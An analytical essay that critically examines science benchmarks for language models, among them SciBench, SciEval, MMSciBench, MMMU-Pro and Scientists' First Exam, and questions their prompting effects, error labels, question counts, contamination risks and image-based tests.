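One reason to be careful with this result is that the standard prompt asked for a "clear and step-by-step solution" in both settings. The chain-of-thought setting added the two-stage prompting that the AGIEval team had used. The 5-point fall therefore measures the effect of this extra procedure, not the effect of asking a model to show its working.

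The other reason is that an earlier version of the paper reported the opposite result. In that version, chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4's accuracy by 3.43 points, to the same 28.52%. The score without it must have been about 25.1%, compared with 33.79% in the final paper. This baseline changed by almost 9 points, perhaps because the team reran it with a newer GPT-4 or changed the prompt. That change is larger than the effect of chain-of-thought prompting in either version, so we can't tell from these figures whether the prompting helped or hurt.

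Worked examples made little difference to GPT-4's average when it also wrote a chain of thought. In the earlier version, GPT-4 scored 28.52% without examples and 28.35% with them. With examples, it solved one more problem in each of the two quantum chemistry textbooks, which raised its scores by 2.94 and 2.56 points. Wang and colleagues cite these small gains to suggest that examples help more in specialised fields.

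Python had larger effects, both positive and negative. In the earlier version of the paper, few-shot prompting with Python beat few-shot chain of thought by 7.92 points for GPT-3.5 and 7.45 points for GPT-4. In the final version, GPT-4-Turbo's score fell from 39.45% with few-shot chain of thought to 28.47% with Python, which meant 64 fewer problems solved. GPT-4-Turbo scored 40.99% in the plain zero-shot setting, only 13 problems behind GPT-4's best result with examples and Python.

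The way the team used Python may have contributed to such losses. The team extracted the program from the model's reply, ran it and took the output as the final answer. They did not return the output to the model, so it could not revise the program after a crash or an absurd result. The average also doesn't show how many of GPT-4-Turbo's programs crashed and how many ran but used a wrong formula.

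In the earlier version, GPT-4 scored 12.79 points lower and GPT-3.5 scored 4.12 points lower when writing programs in Wolfram Language, a programming language for mathematics, than with few-shot chain of thought. Many programs had simple errors. Wolfram Language reserves the letter E for a mathematical constant, for example, but physicists and chemists use E for energy. It also forbids underscores in variable names, though Python programmers often use them. In one case, GPT-3.5 used Simpson's rule, a standard way to approximate an integral, but its program tried to add a list of nine items to a list of three. Wolfram Language cannot combine lists of unequal length, so the program returned an error message instead of 0.693. Wrong answers of this kind are weak evidence about a model's knowledge of science or mathematics.

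Newer models have made some of these comparisons less relevant. In *AI Reasoning Models for Problem Solving in Physics* (2025), researchers gave o3-mini 408 text-only problems from *Fundamentals of Physics*, one of SciBench's ten textbooks, with no instructions beyond the problem itself. They considered it unnecessary to ask a reasoning model to work step by step. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) reports that worked examples can even lower such a model's performance.

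### The closed exams

SciBench also has a closed set of questions from seven university exams in data mining, machine learning and differential equations. Wang and colleagues thought models were less likely to have seen these in training. They report 103 questions, but the counts for the individual exams add up to 104, which is also the number Davis and Aaronson give.

| Exam | Questions | Maximum points | GPT-4, zero-shot | GPT-4, zero-shot chain of thought |
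|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Mining, midterm | 25 | 90 | 56 | 58 |
| Data Mining, final | 24 | 75 | 44 | 32 |
| Machine Learning, midterm | 12 | 56 | 30 | 40 |
| Machine Learning, final | 16 | 75 | 37 | 35 |
| Differential Equations, exam 1 | 8 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| Differential Equations, exam 2 | 8 | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Differential Equations, final | 11 | 95 | 25 | 15 |
| **Total** | **104** | **591** | **297** | **300** |

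Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4's total score by only three points out of 591, although its score on one exam doubled and its score on another fell by more than a quarter. Some exams have only eight questions, so one or two answers can cause swings that large.

The paper gives two averages for GPT-4 on this set, 51.57% and 57.54%. The correct average for the whole set is 51.57%, the mean of its percentages on all seven exams with chain-of-thought prompting. The 57.54% figure leaves out the differential equations final, on which GPT-4 scored 15 of 95 points.

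Wang and colleagues give student averages only for the Data Mining course. For the other five exams, a score of 50 out of 100 could be well below the class average or close to it, depending on how hard the exam was.

The exams also differ from the textbook problems in format. About 39 of the 104 questions are multiple-choice or true/false, most of them in data mining. The small model LLaMA-2-7B got 24 of 90 points on the data mining midterm but 5 of 295 in differential equations, where nearly every question is free-response. Some of those 24 points probably came from guessing, though the difference in subject may also explain part of the gap.

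### Ten skills and who lacks them

A wrong number does not reveal which step failed, so Wang and colleagues tried to sort the mistakes by missing skill. Two college students compared GPT-3.5's wrong solutions with the textbook's worked solutions, marked the line where each went wrong and wrote down why. With some help from GPT-4, the team condensed 112 of these notes into ten skills:

- *Logical decomposition*: splitting a problem into smaller parts and seeing how they relate
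- *Identification of assumptions*: recognising which assumptions the problem needs
- *Spatial perception*: picturing molecules, forces or fields
- *Causal reasoning*: understanding cause and effect
- *Problem deduction*: inferring a solution or principle from the given information
- *Abstract reasoning*: handling concepts that nobody can perceive physically
- *Scientific literacy*: knowing principles, terms and methods
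- *Code conversion*: translating a solution into a program
- *Logical reasoning*: making a sound argument and spotting fallacies
- *Calculation*: doing the mathematics accurately

GPT-3.5 labelled the mistakes, because labelling every one by hand would have been expensive. It received the problem, the correct solution and the wrong solution, and chose one skill from the list. People then checked the labels and discarded about 20% of them.

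Calculation errors made up 29.0% of GPT-3.5's errors in the zero-shot setting and 13.6% with zero-shot chain of thought. The share of causal reasoning errors rose, but this doesn't show that chain-of-thought prompting damaged the model's causal reasoning, because a share can rise without any additional errors. For example, if a model makes 100 errors, 29 in calculation and 20 in causal reasoning, and a new prompt prevents 18 of the calculation errors and changes nothing else, 82 errors remain. Calculation then accounts for 13% of the errors, and the share for causal reasoning rises from 20% to 24%, although the number of causal reasoning errors is still 20.

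In the earlier version of the paper, causal reasoning errors fell slightly, from 17.0% to 15.2%, while calculation errors fell from 24.1% to 7.1%. These percentages fit counts out of 112, the number of textbook problems with worked solutions, which would mean GPT-3.5 made 27 calculation errors without chain-of-thought prompting and 8 with it. The final paper's figures of 29.0% and 13.6% fit the same counts if they are shares of 93 and 59 labelled errors, so the final paper may have left out errors without a label. If so, labelled errors fell by 34 with chain-of-thought prompting, although GPT-3.5's accuracy on the scored problems rose by only 2.6 points. Missing labels would explain this better than improved answers, and they could also account for some of the fall in calculation errors.

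### How far to trust the labels

Two annotators checked 151 labels and accepted 123 of them, or 81%. The examples in the paper are less reassuring than that rate.

One problem is to find the wavelength of an electron moving at 1% of the speed of light. The wavelength is Planck's constant divided by momentum, which comes to 243 picometres. With a chain of thought, ChatGPT used the relativistic formula for momentum and got 8.09 picometres. The classifier labelled this a failure of causal reasoning because the relativistic formula was unnecessary and had led to a wrong value. The formula was unnecessary, but at this speed it changes the momentum by only 0.005%. ChatGPT's momentum was wrong by a factor of 30 because it had miscalculated. Without a chain of thought, ChatGPT also made an arithmetic mistake, which the classifier correctly labelled as a calculation error. Wang and colleagues use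 this pair to illustrate how chain-of-thought prompting changes the type of error, but both answers were wrong because of miscalculation.

Another problem is to find the weight of the air in a living room. The textbook solution multiplies the volume by the density of air and gets 418 newtons. The model used the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, and assumed a room temperature of 20°C. This method is valid and gives about 417 newtons if the arithmetic is right. The model answered 101,640 newtons, although the numbers in its last line multiply to about 458. The classifier attributed the error to the assumption about the gas and filed it under *identification of assumptions*.

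The classifier can also choose a fair label but explain it incorrectly. When asked for the mean speed of nitrogen molecules, the model gave the root-mean-square speed, a different kind of average that is somewhat higher. *Scientific literacy* is a fair label for that error. But the classifier said that the model's formula applies only to ideal gases while the textbook's applies to all gases, when both formulas come from the same distribution of speeds in an ideal gas. In a problem about four-letter code words, the classifier faulted the model for ignoring a condition that all the letters must differ, but the printed question doesn't include that condition.

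Two of these mistakes moved calculation errors into other categories. If that happened often, SciBench's error profiles understate the share of calculation errors, particularly with chain-of-thought prompting, where longer solutions contain more steps that the classifier could flag instead. Several skills also overlap, so a person could reasonably file the same mistake under logical decomposition, problem deduction or logical reasoning. The classifier had to choose one skill even if a solution contained several errors. The 81% is how often the annotators found a label acceptable after seeing it. A better test would have had them label the errors independently and then measured how often they agreed with each other and with GPT-3.5.

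Later studies have looked more directly at models' intermediate steps. *Symbolic or Numerical?* (2025) recorded the full chains of thought of reasoning models and ordinary chat models on SciBench's text-only physics problems and assessed the steps as well as the answers. *Classroom Final Exam* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) broke instructors' solutions to university homework and exam problems into steps. It found that strong models could often answer the intermediate questions correctly but had trouble reaching and keeping the right intermediate results over a whole solution. GPT-4 had failed in much the same way on the Planck problem, where it used the right law but got the value at 450 nanometres wrong. An intermediate result is easier to check than a label such as "causal reasoning", though a model that takes a different valid route may never produce the instructor's.

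## What does SciEval measure with its four levels of ability?

SciEval labels its questions by the ability they test, whereas SciBench looks for missing skills in a model's wrong answers. Every model therefore gets a separate SciEval score for each of four abilities, but these scores are informative only if the labels match what the questions require.

### Six levels of learning, four abilities

Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to plan courses and exams, covers thinking, feelings and physical skills. Sun and colleagues used the part about thinking. *RouterArena* (2025) defines its six levels roughly as follows:

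- *Remember*: recall or recognise a fact or term
- *Understand*: explain or summarise an idea
- *Apply*: use knowledge to solve a problem
- *Analyse*: take information apart and see how the pieces relate
- *Evaluate*: judge something by evidence or criteria
- *Create*: combine elements into something new

In SciEval, basic knowledge is mostly a matter of remembering. Knowledge application requires a model to understand, apply and analyse. Sun and colleagues describe scientific calculation as a specialised kind of application that needs more complex reasoning. Research ability is the top category. It involves evaluation, and it covers formulating problems, designing experiments, analysing data and summarising results. (SciKnowEval later used a scheme with five levels.)

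Bloom's taxonomy has no separate level for calculation. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) lists "calculate", "demonstrate" and "use" as examples of *apply*. A calculation question may be harder than an application question, but including numbers doesn't by itself make it test a higher level of thinking.

### Questions from a website, rewritten by GPT-4

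Most of SciEval's fixed questions come from Socratic, a website where users answer study questions. Sun and colleagues downloaded its biology, chemistry and physics questions, filtered them with simple rules and asked GPT-4 whether each one would work as a multiple-choice question. They then used a single prompt to have GPT-4 shorten the website's answer, write three wrong answers of similar length that were as confusing as possible, and label the question as basic knowledge, application or calculation. People checked GPT-4's work, but the paper does not report how many errors they found.

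This made it easy to produce thousands of questions. But GPT-4 was also tested on them, and it may be better than other models at rejecting wrong answers that it wrote itself. Sun and colleagues did not compare GPT-4's options with options written by people, so the size of any advantage is unknown.

The remaining fixed questions come from three existing datasets. MedQA has questions from American medical board exams, and PubMedQA has questions about biomedical papers. The third is the reagent-selection task from *What can Large Language Models do in chemistry?* (2023), which asks for the most suitable reagent for a reaction. Sun and colleagues used a random 40% of it.

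The paper gives these counts for the fixed questions:

| Ability | Biology | Chemistry | Physics | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic knowledge | 2,147 | 2,914 | 456 | 5,517 |
| Knowledge application | 1,379 | 3,720 | 36 | 5,135 |
| Scientific calculation | 301 | 3,401 | 1,165 | 4,867 |
| Research ability | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| **Sum** | **4,827** | **10,035** | **1,657** | **16,519** |

Sun and colleagues print 4,830 as the biology total, which is why their subject totals add up to 16,522. The scores suggest a larger error in the chemistry counts. GPT-4 got 92.94% in basic knowledge, 30.24% in application and 68.79% in calculation. Weighted by the counts in the table, these scores average 61.5%, but the paper reports 69.38%. The reported average would match if there were about 1,720 chemistry application questions instead of 3,720. With that correction, GPT-3.5's scores and GPT-4's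 overall score of 73.93% also match the counts.

SciEval also has 2,000 regenerated chemistry questions, which Sun and colleagues classify as application. They say that the table leaves these out, but it probably includes them. If so, SciEval has about 14,500 fixed questions, and about 17,400 with all the regenerated ones, which is fairly close to the "about 18,000" in the text. The figure of 15,901 remains unexplained. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2024) used that figure again in *SciDFM*, where they tested a science model from the same group.

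### Do the labels hold?

The question about the number of atoms in 3.5 moles of arsenic could reasonably count as basic knowledge, application or calculation. A mole of any element contains 6.02 × 10²³ atoms, so the answer is 3.5 times that number, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. All four options have the same power of ten, so a model only needs to recall the constant and multiply 6.02 by 3.5. A wrong answer would not show which of these two steps went wrong.

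GPT-4 had to make thousands of such decisions. Its prompt, as printed in the paper, names the three categories but doesn't define them. Other researchers have had mixed results using language models for similar work. In *How Effective is GPT-4 Turbo in Generating School-Level Questions from Textbooks* (2024), a teacher agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on the Bloom level of 65% to 69% of the questions at three levels. *MicroVQA* (2025), a benchmark on microscope images, reports that language models systematically rated questions at too high a level, and that an expert labeled 200 examples to correct this. *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024) notes that educators themselves often disagree about the definitions of the levels.

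The scores by category are another way to check the labels. The table shows them for GPT-4 and two small models: Galactica-6.7B, which Meta trained on scientific text, and Stanford's Alpaca-7B. The models answered directly, without worked examples, except in the second column.

| Category | GPT-4 | GPT-4, three examples | Galactica-6.7B | Alpaca-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, basic knowledge | 94.3 | 95.0 | 66.9 | 62.3 |
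| Biology, application | 80.8 | 81.6 | 36.4 | 37.8 |
| Biology, calculation | 89.1 | 91.0 | 57.7 | 50.2 |
| Biology, research ability | 67.1 | 78.0 | 68.1 | 72.4 |
| Chemistry, basic knowledge | 92.9 | 93.2 | 54.5 | 48.5 |
| Chemistry, application | 30.2 | 66.2 | 79.8 | 49.7 |
| Chemistry, calculation | 68.8 | 71.2 | 33.0 | 33.6 |
| Physics, basic knowledge | 92.7 | 93.1 | 57.6 | 55.4 |
| Physics, application | 93.1 | 96.6 | 65.5 | 79.3 |
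| Physics, calculation | 53.7 | 57.8 | 19.6 | 28.6 |

GPT-4 did better at calculation than at application in biology but much worse at calculation than at application in physics, so the abilities do not consistently increase in difficulty. This alone doesn't prove that the labels are wrong. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) also reports that models' accuracy did not fall steadily from lower to higher Bloom levels, and that the pattern differed between fields.

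SciEval has too few physics application questions to measure that ability precisely. It has only 36, and Sun and colleagues set some aside for worked examples and validation. The scores are consistent with a test of 29 questions. GPT-4's 93.1% would then mean 27 correct answers, and one more would have raised its score by 3.4 points.

The chemistry application scores are stranger. Galactica-6.7B beat GPT-4 by almost 50 points, but fell to 22.9% when it wrote a chain of thought. Vicuna-13B dropped from 53.9% to 9.9% when it got three worked examples, and Claude-instant scored 10.9%, far below chance. A model's knowledge of chemistry doesn't change this much with the prompt. One possible explanation is that the same letter is correct unusually often, so a model's score depends on which letter it prefers. Another is that the marking program misread many replies. Either way, the category affects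 overall scores. Three worked examples raised GPT-4's overall score on the fixed questions from 73.93% to 80.09%, and roughly 4 of those 6 points came from chemistry application.

### A yes or no about a medical paper

All 1,000 fixed questions on research ability come from *PubMedQA*, which Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) built from biomedical papers whose titles are questions. One question is whether taking statins before coronary bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, afterwards. The model reads the abstract without its conclusion and answers yes, no or maybe. Here the abstract reports atrial fibrillation in 16% of patients on statins and 33% of the others, a statistically significant difference, and the correct answer is yes.

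Judging what results show is a research skill. Nearly all of the 200 questions that Jin and colleagues examined required some reasoning about quantities. But in about three quarters of them, the abstract also included an interpretation of the numbers in words, such as "significantly lower", which makes the conclusion easier to guess. The model doesn't have to formulate a problem or design a study, although Sun and colleagues include both in their definition of research ability. As the *MicroVQA* paper points out, multiple-choice questions can't test *create*, and neither can questions answered with yes, no or maybe.

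The answer key is also lopsided, with 55.2% yes, 33.8% no and 11.0% maybe. A program that always answered yes would therefore beat Claude-v1.3, which scored 46.0% in SciEval. Vicuna-13B scored 33.8%, the same as a program that always answered no. Alpaca-7B beat GPT-4 by five points, but that does not show it was the better researcher. With three worked examples, GPT-4 reached 78.0%, the same score that Jin and colleagues report for one person working without the conclusion. *BioMedLM* (2024) lists 81.0% for BioGPT, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters that its makers had trained further for this kind of question.

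*Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* left this category out of its collection of reasoning questions because the questions were relevant to research but did not need much reasoning. The paper sampled 20 questions from a category and dropped the category if even one question did not require both outside knowledge and several steps of reasoning. It also dropped the basic knowledge category. On samples from the application and calculation categories, six models from 2025 scored between 82.7% and 87.5%.

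### Questions that a program can regenerate

SciEval includes 2,890 questions that a program can regenerate. The 2,000 chemistry questions use data from PubChem, a public database of molecules. Some ask for a molecule's SMILES expression, which represents its structure as a line of characters. For example, the SMILES expression for glycine, a simple amino acid, is C(C(=O)O)N. Python scripts generate the 890 physics questions, each of which has four options.

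| Model | Fixed questions | Molecules, exact answer | Physics, direct | Physics, chain of thought | Physics, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.93 | 11.05 | 25.84 | 17.98 | 51.01 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.97 | 7.65 | 21.80 | 47.19 | 25.39 |
| Galactica-30B | 54.96 | 0.90 | 22.47 | 14.72 | 22.58 |
| LLaMA-13B | 36.96 | 0.30 | 7.08 | 5.84 | 22.70 |

GPT-4's accuracy fell from 73.93% on the fixed questions to 25.84% on the new physics questions. This drop doesn't prove that GPT-4 had memorised the fixed questions, because they include thousands about basic facts, while the new physics questions are all calculations. A fairer comparison is with the fixed physics calculations, where GPT-4 scored 53.7% directly and 57.8% with three examples. On that comparison, the gap is 28 points when GPT-4 answers directly and 7 points with examples. GPT-3.5 had a gap of 13 to 16 points in all three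 settings.

Leaked questions or harder new questions could explain gaps of this size. Sun and colleagues could have separated these explanations by asking the model a fixed question twice, the second time with only its numbers changed. Leaks are possible because SciEval includes all 1,000 expert-labelled PubMedQA questions, and the training data for SciDFM, the group's later model, list 500 PubMedQA questions.

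The physics scores also depend heavily on how a model had to reply. For a direct answer, the model had to give only a letter and could not write out a calculation, so a score near chance is unsurprising. With a chain of thought, GPT-4 could write out its calculations, yet it got only 160 of 890 questions right. Random guessing would get about 222 right and would almost never score as low as 160.

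Sun and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's frequent use of wrong formulas, which could push a score below chance if the wrong options are the results of common mistakes. GPT-4 may also have calculated a number that matched no option and then given no letter, or the marking program may have failed to find its letter in the longer reply. LLaMA-13B's direct score suggests that missing or unreadable letters were a problem for at least some models. It got 63 of 890 questions right, about what guessing would produce if only 250 or so replies contained a usable letter. Sun and colleagues do not report how often a reply had none.

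GPT-4 answered 51.01% correctly after seeing three examples, so it could do at least a good part of the physics. The 17.98% score also measures something besides physics ability, and Sun and colleagues should not have treated it as a measure of that ability without checking the replies.

The molecule questions are harder to compare with the fixed set because they have no options. GPT-4 got 221 of 2,000 exactly right. Exact matching is harsh for SMILES because the same molecule can have several valid strings. Glycine, for example, can also be written NCC(=O)O. Sun and colleagues therefore also report BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts overlapping fragments of text. It gives partial credit, but a string can share many fragments with the correct one and still describe a different molecule.

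Regenerating questions also gives less protection in chemistry than in physics. A script can put new numbers into a physics formula, so the model has to do a new calculation. But the answer to a new question about a molecule is still a fact available in PubChem. SciDFM's training data include about 18 billion tokens (pieces of text) from that database, so a model like this may have already learned the answers to new questions.

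### Did Galactica calculate better than GPT-4?

Sun and colleagues claim that Galactica surpassed GPT-4 on the regenerated calculation problems, which would be remarkable for a much weaker model. They use this result to argue that training on scientific text helps. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) report in *Galactica* that they trained the model on over 48 million papers, textbooks and lecture notes, and on millions of compounds and proteins.

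The claim rests on the mean squared error for the chemistry questions with numerical answers:

MSE = (1/n) × Σ (model's answer − correct answer)²,

where n is the number of questions and Σ means adding up the squared errors for all of them. Lower is better. Galactica-30B had an error of 486 and GPT-4 had 891.

Because the errors are squared, a few large misses can dominate the average. On a hypothetical set of 1,000 numerical questions, a model that got 999 exactly right and missed one by 944 would have a mean squared error of 891, the same as GPT-4. A model that missed all 1,000 by 22 would have a lower error, 484. By exact match, GPT-4 got 11.05% of the molecule questions right and Galactica-30B got 0.90%.

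The ranking also changes with the prompt. With a chain of thought, GPT-4's error fell to 156 and Galactica-30B's rose to 12,156. With three worked examples, GPT-4's error was 192 and Galactica-30B's was 265. Vicuna-13B had a lower error than both, at 89, but got only 1.8% of the molecule questions exactly right. On the fixed calculation questions, GPT-4 scored more than 20 points higher than Galactica-30B in every subject.

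The error figures are also odd. Sun and colleagues say they counted a reply without a number as a squared error of 10 billion. Even if all 2,000 questions had numerical answers, one such reply would add 5 million to a model's average, but the highest average they report is about 1.1 million. Either every model gave a number every time, or the published figures do not follow the stated rule.

The paper also makes the more modest claim that Galactica did better than other models of similar size. Galactica-6.7B scored 50.87% on the fixed questions, against 48.44% for ChatGLM2-6B, a general model from Tsinghua University. But this lead depends on the strange scores in chemistry application. Without that category, ChatGLM2-6B would be ahead by almost 4 points. These results are therefore poor evidence that training on science helps, though it may well do so.

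### Were the questions ever updated?

In the paper, Sun and colleagues promise to update the regenerated questions regularly and to provide a stable version for fair comparisons. They first uploaded files to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, on 27 July 2023. In May 2025, the file list still showed the original versions of both regenerated sets. A June 2026 copy of the project's GitHub page still includes the promise of regular updates but lists no newer set.

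Without updates, regenerated questions can leak into training data like any others. The published files include code for marking answers but not for generating questions, so other researchers can't easily make new ones. They also can't repeat the original test exactly, because the public questions differ from those used for the published scores.

### Twelve experiments marked by hand

The last part of SciEval comes closest to the paper's definition of research ability. Its questions cover the principle, procedure and analysis of results for twelve experiments from university courses, four in each subject. The average scores out of 100 were 93.31 for GPT-4, 88.27 for GPT-3.5, 61.12 for Baidu's ERNIE Bot and 33.69 for iFLYTEK's SparkDesk. Most of the smaller models were not tested on this part because the questions were too long for them.

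Sun and colleagues found that the models were good at explaining principles and designing experiments but worse at analysing results. This is plausible, since many textbooks describe standard procedures, while a particular set of measurements may be new to the model. However, the paper gives only one score per experiment, not separate scores for each type of question, so readers can't see how large the difference was. It was probably moderate for GPT-4, because even if analysis carried a third of the marks and GPT-4 lost marks only there, it would still have earned about 80% of the marks for analysis.

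The paper does not report how many people marked the answers, what marking scheme they used, or whether they knew which model had written each answer. It also gives no student scores, so readers can't tell whether 93.31 is exceptional or normal for someone who has taken the course. The files the team published on Hugging Face don't include the experiment questions, so other researchers can't use those files to test newer models on this part of SciEval.

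## What changes when a question includes a picture?

SciEval and AGIEval contain no pictures. Even SciEval's questions about laboratory experiments use only text, although real results often come as graphs, spectra or microscope images. SciBench has 177 problems with pictures, almost all from two books, with about 109 from *Calculus: Early Transcendentals* and about 61 from *Fundamentals of Physics*. Only three are chemistry problems, so SciBench can show little about how well models read spectra or drawings of molecules.

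Leaving out questions with pictures affects some subjects far more than others. A text-only SciBench would lose 68% of its calculus problems and 43% of its introductory physics problems, but only 1% of its chemistry problems. These shares reflect which problems Wang and colleagues chose, and the textbooks may have a different mix. A text-only version of a school exam leaves out the questions that depend on a map, a circuit diagram or a geometric figure. GAOKAO-Eval used full exam papers, so it is closer to what students face.

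### One figure that matters and one that doesn't

In a SciBench problem from *Fundamentals of Physics*, a 2-kilogram particle moves along a line, and the sum of its kinetic and potential energy stays constant. A figure plots its potential energy against its position. The particle moves at 4 metres per second when it is at 6.5 metres, and the task is to find its speed at 4.5 metres.

1. The kinetic energy at 6.5 metres is ½ × 2 × 4² = 16 joules.
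2. The graph shows a potential energy of 0 there, so the total is 16 joules.
3. The graph shows a potential energy of 7 joules at 4.5 metres, which leaves 9 joules of kinetic energy.
4. Solving ½ × 2 × v² = 9 gives a speed of 3 metres per second.

The second and third steps need the graph. A model that can't see it and assumes the potential energy stays the same will wrongly answer 4. The reading doesn't have to be exact, because SciBench accepts answers within 5% of the key. Any value from about 6.1 to 7.9 joules in the third step still earns the mark.

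A calculus problem asks for the volume of the solid formed by rotating the region between y = x and y = x² about the x-axis. The curves meet at x = 0 and x = 1, and each slice of the solid is a ring with outer radius x and inner radius x². The volume is therefore

V = ∫₀¹ π(x² − x⁴) dx = π(1/3 − 1/5) = 2π/15.

The figure helps a student picture the ring, but the text already gives both curves and the axis, so a model that can't process images could still solve this problem.

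Wang and colleagues also print a picture problem about salt water flowing through a tank. The drawing of the tank isn't needed either, because the text gives the volume, the flow rate and the concentration of the incoming water. This example comes from the differential equations textbook, although their table lists no picture problems for that book.

### What did SciBench's picture experiment measure?

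In the SciBench experiment, GPT-4 received each question with a caption and any text extracted from the image, instead of the image itself. Google's Bard wrote the captions, and a character-recognition program called EasyOCR extracted the text. GPT-4's highest score was 13.8%, when it wrote a program for the calculation. The best open model, LLaVA-LLaMA-2-13B, received the images themselves and scored 7.4%.

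GPT-4's score depends on the captions as well as on its reasoning. If the captions contained everything needed for 40% of the problems and GPT-4 solved 35% of those, it would score 14%, the same as if every caption were perfect and it solved only 14% of the problems. In the particle problem, a caption such as "a graph of potential energy against position" omits the 7 joules. EasyOCR might extract the numbers on the axes, but not the height of the curve at 4.5 metres. GPT-4 would then fail however good its physics was.

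The comparison with LLaVA doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the image, either. GPT-4 was a much stronger language model and could use code, so its lead isn't evidence that captions work better than images. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models have substantial potential to use visual information in scientific problems. To support this, they would have needed to give GPT-4 the same questions without captions or extracted text. This test is especially informative when the answers are numbers, because lucky guesses are rare and nearly every correct answer would indicate a problem that didn't need its picture.

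The two scores also appear to come from fewer than 177 problems. A score of 13.8% is impossible with 177 problems, since 24 correct answers would give 13.6% and 25 would give 14.1%. The earlier version of SciBench had 94 picture problems, and 13 and 7 correct answers out of 94 match the two scores exactly. If the scores came from that version, GPT-4 led by six problems, which could easily be due to chance.

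### Similar questions with and without images

*MMSciBench* has 3,315 text-only questions and 1,167 questions with an image, all from Chinese high-school mathematics and physics. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 73.2% of the text-only questions correctly but 36.9% of those with an image. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 59.3% to 27.2%.

The text-only and image sets contain different questions, so the drop can't be attributed to the pictures alone. Multiple-choice questions make up 83% of the text-only set but only 61% of the image set, so guessing is less likely to succeed on the image set. This can't explain most of the gap, because in mathematics the two shares are similar, at 61% and 57%, and Gemini's score still fell from 69.6% to 33.7%.

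The questions with images may also need harder reasoning. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, scored 67.4% on the mathematics questions with images, twice Gemini's score. It may have read the images better, but its training to reason at length probably helped too.

*MMSciBench* classified 240 wrong answers to questions that every tested model had failed. On average, 77.1% were reasoning errors and only 7.5% were misread images. But half of the answers were to text-only questions, which have no image to misread, so the share of misreadings among answers to questions with images would be roughly 15%. The sample also favours questions with difficult reasoning, since no model had solved any of them.

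### Pictures of scientific data

For *Scientists' First Exam* (2025), the PrismaX team at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory made images from research data, such as spectra, protein structures and weather records, instead of using textbook diagrams. Experts in astronomy, chemistry, and earth, life and materials science wrote and checked 830 questions, which have an average of 2.3 images each. One question shows a star's spectrum and asks for the star's surface temperature (about 5,402 kelvin).

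The team tried to separate seeing from reasoning by sorting the questions into three levels:

| Level | Questions | Example | o3's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 202 | Count certain peaks in a spectrum | 42.5 |
| Understanding | 503 | Estimate a star's temperature | 30.3 |
| Comparison | 125 | Decide whether a brief event occurred between two images of the sky | 36.5 |

On release, o3 had the best overall score in the main results, 34.08%. Its low perception score suggests that it often made mistakes before any complicated reasoning began. But the levels overlap, because some perception questions, such as identifying a crystal group, also require specialist knowledge. A better test would ask a model to read a value from an image and, separately, to use the correct value when given it. If the model fails only the first task, its problem is reading the image.

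o3's score of 34.08% includes credit for partly correct answers, because GPT-4o graded every answer from 0 to 10. The team limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, a severe restriction for reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 8.04% because it often used up its tokens before it finished answering. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, it scored 46.15%, well above o3's published result. The team repeated the test only for Gemini models, so o3's score with the higher limit is unknown.

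### Putting the question inside the image

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) contains about 11,500 college-level questions with images from 30 subjects, but some can be answered without the image. One question that seems to need its figure asks for the labels of the five stages of a virus infecting a bacterium, marked A to E in the figure. Llama-3-70B, which accepts only text, answered correctly because only one option listed the stages in their natural order.

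In *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried to remove such shortcuts. They dropped a question if at least three of four text-only models answered it correctly more than five times in ten attempts without the image. They then selected 1,730 of the remaining questions and increased the options from four to as many as ten. For a second version, people photographed or took screenshots of each question on a display, so the model received the question, options and figure as a single image.

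| Model, accuracy in % | Original MMMU | After filtering, four options | Ten options | Question inside the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 64.7 | 54.0 | 49.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3 | 63.7 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 56.8 | 52.3 | 38.0 | 24.0 |
| VILA-1.5-40B | 51.9 | 46.8 | 35.9 | 14.1 |
| Random guessing | 22.1 | 24.9 | 12.8 | 12.4 |

GPT-4o's score fell by 19.4 points in total, but more than half of that drop came from adding answer options, which has little to do with how well the model interprets images. Putting the question inside the image lowered its score by only 4.3 points. The same change lowered LLaVA-OneVision-72B's score by 14 points and brought VILA-1.5-40B's close to chance.

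Difficulty reading the words does not fully explain these losses. When Yue and colleagues asked models to copy out the text in the images, LLaVA-OneVision-72B did about as well as another open model, InternVL2-Llama3-76B. But InternVL2 scored 38.0% on the questions themselves, 14 points higher than LLaVA-OneVision. All of these models date from 2024, so the table shows how each change to the test affected their scores, not what current models can do.

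### Taking the image away

Researchers can also remove the image and ask the question again. *MM-CoT* (2025) reports that this cut accuracy by 30% to 60% on its image questions, in a test that included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), open models lost 34 to 61 percentage points on the basic questions. Such large losses are good evidence that a benchmark's images matter, but they don't show how accurately a model reads them.

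*KMMMU* (2026), a paper on a Korean benchmark, helps explain why a model can answer some questions without the picture. It examines 60 questions that GPT-5-Mini answered correctly from text alone. In some, the text contained most of the important conditions, as in the calculus problem about the rotated region. In others, the model could rely on general knowledge, eliminate options, or reconstruct a standard diagram from the form of the answers.

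When a benchmark's images are withheld, the wording of the prompt can change a model's score. *Mirage* (Asadi, 2026) reports that leading models readily described images they had not been given and scored strikingly high on general and medical benchmarks without any images. One model ranked first on a standard chest X-ray benchmark this way. Scores fell markedly when the prompt told the models that they had no image and should guess.

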